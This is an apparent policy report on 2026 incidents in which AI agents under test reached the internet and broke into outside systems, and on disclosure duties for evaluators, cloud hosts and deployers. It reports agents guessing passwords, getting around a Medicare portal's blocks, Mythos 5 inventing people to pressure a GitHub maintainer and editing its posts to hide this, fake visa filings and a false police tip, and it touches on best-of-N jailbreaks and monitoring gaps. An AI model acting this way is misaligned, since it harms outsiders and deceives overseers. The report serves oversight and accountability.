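| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic, from 27 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | OpenAI reports that they know, but does not say who told them |
| Meta | Irregular, late July | 5 August, confirming a press report | Irregular says it made sure that affected parties knew |
| Google | Irregular, late July | 18 September, after press questions | Google says it made sure that they knew |

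Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a CNN report quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). Irregular told Reuters that the problem was the "exact same" one Anthropic had already disclosed, according to *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (The Nightly, 2026). Fortune (2026) credits the Information, a technology news site, with breaking the story.

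Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and using credentials it found in public repositories in the others. Google said nothing in public for about seven weeks after hearing from Irregular. In Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Heather Adkins, a Google vice president in charge of security engineering, says the company made sure the three knew. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) adds that Google informed federal authorities, and that the company said it stayed quiet because Gemini had done no damage and had disconnected when it detected its mistake. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws.

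That comparison is weak, because companies that run bug bounties invite people to attack them. Gemini may well have stopped each time, but the evidence for this is Google's own statement. Even if it did, that is little evidence that other developers' models would have stopped in the same environment, and Claude Opus 4.7 did not.

Irregular published its own account in mid-August, saying it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" out of respect for their processes. But Google, which Irregular later said had known since July, did not comment for another month. Elsewhere the account refers to "some of the relevant parties", which is more accurate, but anyone reading it in August would have supposed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only developers involved. Irregular had earlier declined to say whether there were further incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular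 faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, and it gave no total in August either.

Irregular maintained that its customers' disclosures all concerned one issue in one scenario, so they were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause does not make several break-ins a single incident. Anthropic's account supports him, since it describes three scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. Irregular's description fits the cases that other developers reported later better than it fits the package on PyPI. All the cases involved an internet connection that should not have been there.

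The Record was less fair in reporting that Irregular did not say whether it had notified the victims. Irregular wrote that it had ensured the affected parties were told, but it did not say how many there were or when they were told.

### A warning that concerned several customers

Nobody had decided in advance who would be responsible for such a warning. Each developer knew about its own runs, while Irregular knew which developers had used the environment. Irregular learned of the fault from Anthropic and told OpenAI two days later, which was fast for 2026.

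Charnock and colleagues consider it a security risk that evaluators who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. In this case, though, Irregular needed to do so. It could tell each customer about that customer's runs without revealing another's secrets, but an evaluator that read its confidentiality agreements very strictly might have hesitated to explain how it knew where to look.

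Irregular was therefore the obvious party to warn other developers, but it was poorly placed to warn the public, because the companies that pay it had the most to lose from publicity. It let those companies decide when to disclose. The public heard about Meta's and Google's cases through journalists.

The organisations that the models attacked needed a complete account of the attacks. Irregular writes that different models attacked the site with the matching name, so its owner may have received several partial accounts from companies that each knew only what its own model had done. Irregular could have given the owner a complete account if its contracts allowed it to name its customers' models.

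A commentary in SC Media, a publication for security professionals, proposes contract terms for faults that affect more than one customer's tests. The evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, covering the version of the test environment, its network settings, the permitted targets, and the model and safeguards in use. It would have to tell a customer about any serious defect in an environment that the customer's tests had used, even if the defect was found during someone else's test. Most contracts now require notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own engagement. A customer could also require the evaluator to check its past runs against the faulty setup and report the result.

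This last term gives the customer the right to reopen old tests, so a developer that would rather not know could choose not to ask. It would be safer to let the evaluator reopen past tests on its own initiative, and to require it to do so when it discovers a serious defect. The evaluator would then need to keep the transcripts, have permission to reread them, and in some cases have renewed access to the model.

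Developers have reasonable objections to keeping transcripts for longer. It gives thieves more attack methods and commercial secrets to steal, and somebody has to pay for the storage and searching. But monitoring a test as it runs will probably miss some attacks like these. Irregular reports that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, in logs that are full of hacking by design. Anthropic found attacks from April by searching in July, which was possible only because it still had the records. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident.

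Contract terms would do little for victims, because an outside company usually cannot enforce a contract between a developer and an evaluator. The SC Media article also leaves it to the customer to identify any outsiders its tests have touched.

### AISI's test runs in July

AISI also had an incident in the same weeks. Irregular's customers had thought they were testing offline, but AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also turned off the developers' classifiers.

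AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, in which seven models tried to break into two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, aimed at real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project and invented several people to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later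 agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in the open. Only the evaluator running both models could see that one developer's model had made it easier for another's to misbehave.

AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. The institute briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Before publishing, it told GitHub, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had approached. AISI also contacted the other affected parties. It told OpenAI on 3 August, and by the next day both AISI and OpenAI had published accounts.

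AISI named the models, counted the actions and admitted that it had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It had also never told the agents what they must not do online. Irregular disclosed far less. One likely reason is that AISI has no paying customers to protect, although it too needs developers to keep supplying models. AISI had no legal or other obligation to publish.

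Still, AISI was reporting on its own failure, and its statement that no real-world harm resulted rests on its own investigation. It said it intended to ask METR for an independent review, and the two were still discussing its scope. Anthropic was also in talks with METR about reviewing its incidents, and METR later examined part of OpenAI's evidence on Hugging Face. So the industry was relying on one research organisation to check several incidents, and METR depends on some of the same companies for access to their models.

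AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, much as evaluators would under the proposal to reopen old tests. AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, that it had paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and could now resume most of its work, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring. Irregular went further and cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them, according to an unnamed source in Semafor. This protects outsiders, but real attackers use the internet, so an evaluator that tests models without it may underestimate what the models can do.

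### Embedded evaluators and audit laws

In August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, including how the parties notify each other of incidents. A 7 August letter about Meta's incident, published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for tests of frontier models.

The federal government has so far offered voluntary advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) applies to Irregular as much as to Anthropic. It advises them to open channels for affected outsiders to report incidents, coordinate with those outsiders, and notify the government. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes a further recommendation to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. An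 evaluator that followed this advice would behave much as AISI did. But "where appropriate" leaves room for what Google did, and a confidentiality agreement could prevent an evaluator from following the advice.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator could watch training and internal use over months instead of testing a nearly finished model for a few days, and might have noticed the irregular activity that OpenAI saw in May. But embedding also makes evaluators more dependent on their hosts, since they will see more secrets and presumably sign stricter agreements. A company's voluntary promise puts no legal duty on evaluators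 to warn anyone, so much depends on whether their contracts let them report urgent findings outside the company.

In their 2025 versions, two California bills would regulate evaluators, but neither would require them to alert the state or the public as soon as they found a serious danger. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would make AI auditors enrol with the state, bar certain conflicts of interest and let the public report auditors' misconduct. Auditors would deliver their reports to the companies they audited. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. These bodies would report aggregate findings to the state every year, which would help legislators follow trends but come too late to warn anyone about a particular model.

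Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits of large developers from 2028. But an auditor that discovered a concealed break-in would not have to report it. It could report it through the state's public channel if its contract allowed.

American law treats financial auditors more strictly than AI evaluators. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor that finds signs of illegal conduct at a listed company must tell the company. If the matter is serious and the company fails to deal with it, the auditor reports to the board, which then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor must inform the commission within another business day. A similar rule for AI would let the developer assess a finding first but not conceal it. It would also override any confidentiality clause, so an evaluator could not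 lose a lawsuit for reporting it.

The usual objection to a duty to escalate is that developers would hire timid evaluators or show them less. This objection is strong while outside evaluation is voluntary, because a developer can avoid the rule by hiring no evaluator, whereas a listed company must have an auditor. The duty would therefore work best attached to a compulsory audit, and among these measures only the Illinois law requires one.

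## What cloud hosts see and must do about misuse

Evaluators do most of their testing before a model's release. After release, the evidence of danger is in ordinary customer traffic, much of which passes through cloud hosts. Amazon sells models through Bedrock, Google through a catalogue on Google Cloud, and Microsoft through Foundry. All three scan what customers send. How much they keep, who may read it and what the developer learns depend on both the model and the host.

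### What each host keeps and who can read it

At the start of June 2026, AWS told Bedrock customers that its abuse detection was fully automated and that nobody read or stored their requests, but that it might share its classifier results with developers. AWS later introduced its 30-day storage and staff review of Fable traffic. By October, its abuse detection page no longer mentioned sharing classifier results, so it is unclear whether developers still receive them.

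Customers have to opt in to this storage. If a company has set its account to keep nothing, Bedrock rejects its requests to Fable. The company can lock that setting so that no employee can change it. A customer that wants to use Fable without storage must apply for an exemption, and AWS lets Anthropic decide who is eligible.

Google Cloud sorts models into tiers. For most of Google's own Gemini models, software scans the traffic, and Google may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days and let authorised employees read them. Customers that signed a master agreement instead of accepting Google's standard online terms are exempt by default.

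Google calls the most capable models from other developers Advanced AI and applies stricter rules to them. These models include OpenAI's flagship GPT models and every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, Google stores all prompts and answers outside the customer's account for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them if necessary. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, a customer that wants an exemption for an OpenAI model needs OpenAI's approval, even if OpenAI already exempts it as a direct customer.

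Google applies looser rules to its own model. It offers a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive" and keeps that model's logs inside the customer's environment. Google's staff have no right to read them if the customer has a master agreement. Anthropic's and OpenAI's demands probably explain much of the difference.

Google and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of what Anthropic receives. As of November, Google's documentation says customers must share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the data stays in Google's cloud. Google's sentence may be left over from June, when Bedrock had a similar requirement, since it doesn't mention later versions of Fable. But the same page now lists "Model Providers" among those that run automated tools on the logs, whereas in August Google mentioned only itself. Anthropic's software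 may therefore be examining these logs even if its staff never see them.

Microsoft itself hosts OpenAI's models in Foundry and promises customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts or answers. When Microsoft's software detects signs of repeated abuse, it may have another AI model review a sample of the customer's traffic, and Microsoft employees read the sample if necessary. Customers can apply to switch off storage and human review of their traffic, but Microsoft considers only those that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme.

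Anthropic sells Claude in Microsoft Foundry, although Microsoft bills the customer, Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports. Microsoft says Anthropic also runs the model and processes the data. This is true even when the computers belong to Microsoft, and flagged content can go to Anthropic's safety reviewers, according to InfoQ (2026). So Anthropic can review Claude traffic from customers who buy through Microsoft, but not from those who buy through Amazon.

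| Host and model | What the host or developer stores | Who may read it | How a customer can avoid storage | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff, if flagged | Exemption for eligible customers | No prompts or answers |
| Bedrock: most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS describes only automated checks | Exemption for eligible customers | No prompts or answers |
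| Google Cloud: Fable, Mythos and OpenAI's flagship models | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff, if necessary | Exemption, if the developer agrees | Conflicting accounts for Claude |
| Google Cloud: most Gemini models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Google staff | Master agreement | Google is the developer |
| Foundry: OpenAI models | A sample of suspicious traffic | Microsoft staff, if necessary | Microsoft's approval | No prompts or answers |
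| Foundry: Claude Fable | All traffic, at least 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers, if flagged | Exemption for eligible customers | Anthropic runs the model |

### Confidentiality and the detection of misuse

A host that scans each request and then deletes it will miss attacks that are only visible across many requests. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. Any one variation might look like a typing error, but hundreds together are obviously an attack. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some misuse involves credentials stolen from businesses, which are hard to detect without noticing a change in the account's behaviour. Microsoft accepts part of this argument, and warns customers who switch off human review that detection may become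 less accurate.

Many customers still can't accept having their data stored. Banks, hospitals and law firms work under rules about who may see privileged documents, inside information or drug-safety reports, and these rules rarely let a cloud company's reviewers see them. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ said that a big Dutch bank had forbidden Claude in Foundry because Anthropic handles the data. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*, Microsoft reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule, while making the model available to other companies in Foundry. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* mentions a report that Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years.

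Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn of 2026. Traffic stays in a cloud account that the customer controls. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of that traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials, and sends any alert to the customer without an Anthropic employee needing to read anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team must now staff the alert queue.

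Sending alerts to the customer should work well against a thief using a bank's credentials, or a bank employee with criminal plans. It works badly if the customer is the culprit, because the alert goes to the people it is about. Anthropic limits that risk by choosing which customers are eligible, and its real-time classifiers still check every request. The larger drawback is that a bank's security team may be the first to see a new way past Claude's safeguards. The bank can't retrain the classifiers, and Anthropic will hear of the problem only if the bank reports it.

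Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes another design, which OpenAI was still testing with early customers in August. The system looks for patterns across related requests without OpenAI retaining the customer's data, then sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. This alerts OpenAI to a possible problem, but without the text it will have difficulty telling a real attack from a false alarm.

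### One harmful project on three services

Suppose someone wants to sabotage a water company and splits the work across services because any single one might notice. On Bedrock, they ask Claude Opus 4.8 to explain the weaknesses in industrial control software they claim to maintain. On Anthropic's own service, they ask Claude Fable 5.1 for a program that changes settings on the same kind of equipment, which an engineer might need. In Foundry, they ask an OpenAI model for emails, supposedly for staff training, that would persuade a water engineer to open an attachment.

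AWS sees a question about software and, because the model is Opus 4.8, keeps no copy. Anthropic keeps the request for the program for at least 30 days, but engineers routinely write such programs. Microsoft has the best chance of noticing the misuse, because phishing emails are a familiar kind of abuse. If its software flags the emails and a reviewer doubts the claim that they are for training, Microsoft can suspend the account. It still won't know that the emails are part of an attack on a water company's equipment.

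Anthropic built the models behind two of the three requests, but it cannot see the request made on Bedrock, and OpenAI cannot see the emails. If the attacker used Fable 5.1 on Bedrock instead, AWS would have a copy of the question and Anthropic would have a copy of the program, but neither could read the other's copy. Even a single host could fail to connect the steps from its records if the attacker waited more than a month between them and nothing was flagged.

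The three companies would have to know that one person was behind the requests to connect them, and the attacker can give each company a different name, payment card and email address. The companies would also need a way to share information. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but information about a suspicious customer doesn't clearly fit any of the three types that its members have agreed to exchange.

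Pooling everyone's prompts would fix this but would violate privacy unacceptably. A more modest option is for hosts and developers to share the identifying details of accounts they have suspended for serious misuse. If Microsoft suspended the writer of the emails, Anthropic could check its last 30 days of records for the same person. This would catch only careless attackers, but there are many of them. Innocent customers would need a way to appeal, since a mistaken suspension by one company could lock them out of the others too.

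### A hacking service that Microsoft shut down

In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using access keys stolen from customers of its Azure OpenAI service. According to the lawsuit it filed that December, a group had built software that used the keys to reach OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, and get past its safeguards, and was selling access to others. The group's operation ran until September, when Microsoft acted to stop it.

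Microsoft sued ten people it had not yet identified over a scheme to abuse generative AI, accusing three of running it and seven of being customers. A court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft named four members, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the material they had produced included fake intimate images of celebrities.

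As host, Microsoft had the logs and could cancel the keys, so it could stop the abuse without OpenAI's involvement. Checking customers' identities would not have helped much, because the requests came from the accounts of legitimate businesses. But Microsoft was also a victim and had its own reasons to go to court, so the case is weak evidence of how hard a host would pursue a large, paying customer with a worrying pattern of requests.

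### What hosts are obliged to do

The EU AI Act and American state laws on frontier AI put reporting duties on a cloud host only for models it has developed itself. Its other obligations come from contracts and general law.

Developers can require a host to monitor traffic as a condition of selling their models. AWS acknowledges that some developers require it to carry out human review, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days' storage for Fable and Mythos on every platform. These terms are the closest thing hosts have to an industry-wide duty to look for misuse. AWS does not promise on its public pages to tell developers what its reviewers learn. Its private contracts may include such a promise, but customers and regulators have no way of knowing.

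Usage policies mostly bind the customer. Someone who uses Claude on Bedrock must follow both AWS's rules and Anthropic's, and AWS advises public bodies to check for limits on uses such as surveillance and predictive policing before they spend money on a model. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't answer. Google and Microsoft reserve similar powers. A host that never used these powers usually wouldn't be breaking a promise to the public.

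United States law is strictest about images of child sexual abuse. A provider that knows of apparent material of this kind must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but does not have to search for it. Bedrock automatically checks images for such material and may block the request.

For other crimes, a host's main duty under American law is not to aid them. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to remove the attackers' organisation from their platforms. By the same reasoning, a host that sells a model to everyone on the same terms is unlikely to be liable for a criminal customer it failed to notice. A host that keeps serving a customer after learning of a specific criminal plan has a much weaker defence. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, allows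 a service provider to tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it to.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring a hosting service to promptly tell the police if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. But the Act defines hosting as storing information at a customer's request. A company that runs a model and deletes the prompt at once may not count as a hosting service, so keeping less data may reduce what it has to report.

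### Hosts as a checkpoint

The best-known case for giving cloud companies a formal role is *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. It proposes that companies renting out computing power verify who their largest AI customers are, as banks must do with theirs, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. A cloud company can cut off rented computing at any time, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip it has shipped. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and colleagues, develops the idea and gives computing providers four jobs: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules.

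The argument is strong for training frontier models. Training one takes so much computing power that few customers can do it, and a provider can see the scale from the number of chips and hours without reading any data. Misuse of a finished model, such as a jailbreak or a phishing email, takes almost no computing power, so a host can find it only by examining what the customer wrote. Heim and Egan's checkpoint would let the government identify who was building a dangerous model but not who was asking one for help with an attack.

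The US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report any that were training large models capable of assisting cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order behind the training reports in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an order he had signed in 2021, but the department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. Even if it had, the rule covered services on which customers can run their own software, so AWS might not have had to verify the identity of someone who only sends prompts to a ready-made model on Bedrock, as in the water company example.

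Identity checks are still worth having for the most capable models, because they make it harder to open a new account after a suspension and intrude less than reading prompts. But they would not have stopped the thieves in Microsoft's case, and they would not stop anyone who paid a front company.

Putting the host in charge of detection also lets it see how customers use its competitors' models. Google's staff may read what companies do with Claude and GPT while Google tries to sell them Gemini. Google's contract limits the review to checking for safe and compliant use, but customers have to trust Google to keep to that limit. Amazon, which also has its own models, is in a similar position. Sending the traffic to the developer instead would remove this conflict, but it would let Anthropic and OpenAI see the data of businesses that chose a cloud host partly to keep it from them.

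Hosts' commercial interests also discourage them from looking. When Bedrock began sending Fable traffic to Anthropic in June, Securosis, a security research firm, complained that without confidentiality Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features. AWS then moved the review back in-house. If one host stores less than its competitors, privacy-conscious customers and criminals will both prefer it. Individual hosts can't be relied on to resist this pressure, which is a good reason for a common minimum on storage. Anthropic's 30-day rule shows that a developer can impose one, though Anthropic can also relax it for customers it wants to keep. Criminals can avoid any such minimum by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

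Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak of Fable 5 in their own tests, so a host can learn things the developer needs to know without relying only on monitoring customers. However the host learns of a new way past the safeguards, it can describe the method without naming the customer or quoting the prompts. Requiring hosts to send developers these descriptions promptly, for every model they sell, would reduce customers' confidentiality only slightly. It would also put AWS's reviewers, who can read flagged Fable traffic that Anthropic can't see, in regular contact with the people who can change the model.

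## Deployers, and outsiders whose systems are affected

A cloud host's reviewer often sees nothing wrong when a model causes a problem. The problem shows up later, in the records of a business that relied on the model's answer or on the server of someone who has never bought an AI product.

### What a deployer can notice

An insurer might run its claims assistant on Claude through Bedrock. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage, or approves a payment it should have left to a human, a reviewer at AWS would see a polite, fluent answer, but the insurer can check that answer against the policy, the payment records and any later complaint. Deployers have an even greater advantage with agents, because only the company whose files an agent works on can compare what the agent did with what it reported doing.

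AWS doesn't keep the traffic of a model such as Claude Opus 4.8, so the insurer may also hold the only record of an exchange. If it deletes its logs, nobody can reconstruct the exchange. But the insurer can't easily tell whether the fault lies in the model, the insurer's own instructions or the host's copy of the software.

Well-documented cases of a developer acting on a deployer's report of dangerous behaviour are hard to find. The closest parallel involves complaints from Claude's users in general about bad answers, not dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, but the company could at first hardly distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. The reports became more frequent and persistent, and in late August Anthropic started an investigation that found three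 separate infrastructure bugs, which it then fixed.

That took several weeks, and it worked because many people complained about the same thing. A warning about danger may come from only one source. If one hospital's agent alters a log to hide a mistake, a developer that waits for a pattern will dismiss the hospital's report. Such a report needs a route separate from ordinary feedback. Anthropic says it has several ways for third parties to report security vulnerabilities and other safety issues, including a public disclosure policy with a form for vulnerabilities. A form like that suits someone who has found a specific vulnerability better than a business whose assistant has behaved strangely for reasons the business can't explain.

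No one has to use a reporting channel just because it exists. The EU will require deployers to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems, and only from December 2027. Deployers also have reasons to keep quiet. A report reveals that their own product misbehaved, and the logs that would prove it contain their customers' data. Deployers can more easily reword the instructions or switch to another model, but that protects only their own customers.

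A contract could change this if it set duties for both sides. The deployer would send a description of any apparently deceptive or unauthorised behaviour, with customer data removed, and keep the logs for a fixed period. The developer would reply by a deadline, say whether it could reproduce the problem, and warn its other customers if it could. The developer's duties may matter more, since a deployer that gets no reply is unlikely to report again.

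### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

A deployer knows which model it uses and whom to call. An outsider whose website an agent breaks into has no contract with the developer and may not know about the break-in.

In June 2026, OpenAI set an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November at a senator's request. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, runs the portal.

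The portal blocked some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had used the public reporting page, without an account or password, to make the server run instructions. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

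OpenAI found the episode while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public.

Nobody there read the email for almost 36 hours. After the weekend, on 15 September, the agency's staff confirmed the flaw with the help of penetration testers, who probe systems for weaknesses. They rated the impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the flaw only on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI caused the longest delay, but the government was also slow to pass on the warning, partly because OpenAI had sent it to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

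By then some officials were worried about publicity. OpenAI had announced that it would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. A member of the minister's staff asked whether the Medicare breach fell into either category. Services Australia's chief information security officer replied that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach himself a few days later. A victim may have its own reasons for wanting silence, so telling the victim does not guarantee that the public will be told.

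Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That fairly describes the data, which included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The flaw is more worrying because it let a stranger run commands on a government server without a password. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had documented the break-in, and a criminal could have used the same route.

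### The hearing in Sydney

On 6 October, a parliamentary committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, after Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and gave two explanations for the delay. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He also said, as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to write to their technical counterparts instead of ministers.

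Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now believed it was "better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. This reflects well on OpenAI but is awkward for Services Australia, whereas Hugging Face detected its intruders itself.

The hearing also showed that many other outsiders were in the same position. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things nobody intended. Its search for such incidents was costing more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that Anthropic had looked through hundreds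 of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia.

The government is considering whether the breach broke existing law and whether to require reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome compulsory reporting. Information Age's November account links the case to plans for AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Anthropic's visa applications

Anthropic found its own cases by extending the review that had uncovered its July break-ins to any test in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found no other incidents as serious as those break-ins, so it looked for milder ones. In late September it found that models had run commands through basic software flaws, bypassed restrictions on public data and submitted forms they should not have.

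The forms included the 20 visa applications that reached the State Department's live website. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says that Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. Anthropic's public account named none of the affected organisations because some had asked not to be named, so the number of applications came from the State Department.

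Accounts differ on when the model filed the applications. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), a State Department official dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and 19 to August 2026. If PJ Media's dates are right, most of the applications went unreported for more than a year. Either way, Anthropic told officials on 8 October, within about two weeks of finding them.

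Anthropic described the impact of all these cases as minimal. The White House task force called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Little harm followed, partly by luck. The visa forms had no effect because they were incomplete, and a spam filter caught the false murder tip that another Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police before any detective saw it. Anthropic told the police nine days after discovering the tip, which was quicker than OpenAI's first attempt at notification in Australia.

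Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour reliably.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the outsider heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | Disputed | Late September | 8 October |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
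| New South Wales government (OpenAI) | About a week before the October hearing | Through live monitoring | Within 48 hours |

### Who has to tell the outsider

Data-breach laws don't help much in cases like these. They are mainly designed to make an organisation tell the people whose data it lost, which assumes the organisation knows it has lost something. Services Australia didn't know, and no personal information is known to have left the portal.

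Under the laws on frontier AI, reports go to a state office or to the European Commission, and the developer is not required to notify the victim as well. CNA says US prosecutors might use existing fraud and hacking statutes against a company that recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime. That would punish the company for the intrusion, not for failing to warn the victim, and fear of prosecution could even discourage companies from giving a warning.

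The nearest thing to a duty in the United States is the Super Intelligence Force's demand of 9 October, which includes notifying affected parties and which the task force called "not optional". But PJ Media points out that the statement gave no penalty for failing to comply, and it is unclear whether the demand protects victims abroad, such as Services Australia. OpenAI set its own targets of six and 12 business days, but they apply to publication. No binding rule in either country sets a fixed deadline for a developer to tell outsiders that its agent has been inside their systems.

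### Early notice or good evidence

Waiting for firmer evidence before warning an affected organisation has some advantages. OpenAI's email was specific and correct, yet Services Australia still needed several days and specialist testers to confirm it. A vague message would have made more work for the agency and been more likely to be ignored. A company searching billions of runs will also find many doubtful matches, and organisations that receive several false alarms may stop reading its warnings.

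Early accounts are often incomplete, too. Anthropic's announcement in July described three break-ins, and Reuters reported a fourth in September. Announcing three of them first does not appear to have harmed anyone. Anthropic has since signed an agreement giving METR access to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so the quick notice did not prevent a more thorough investigation later.

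A developer can also warn a victim before finishing its investigation, because the two need different evidence. The developer may need weeks to work out why its agent misbehaved, whether other runs did the same, and what to change in training. To protect itself, the victim only needs to know which system the agent entered, when and how it got in, and what it touched, and the developer's transcript should contain most of that from the start. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August. Even a partial description would have let Services Australia start looking for the flaw while OpenAI worked on the rest.

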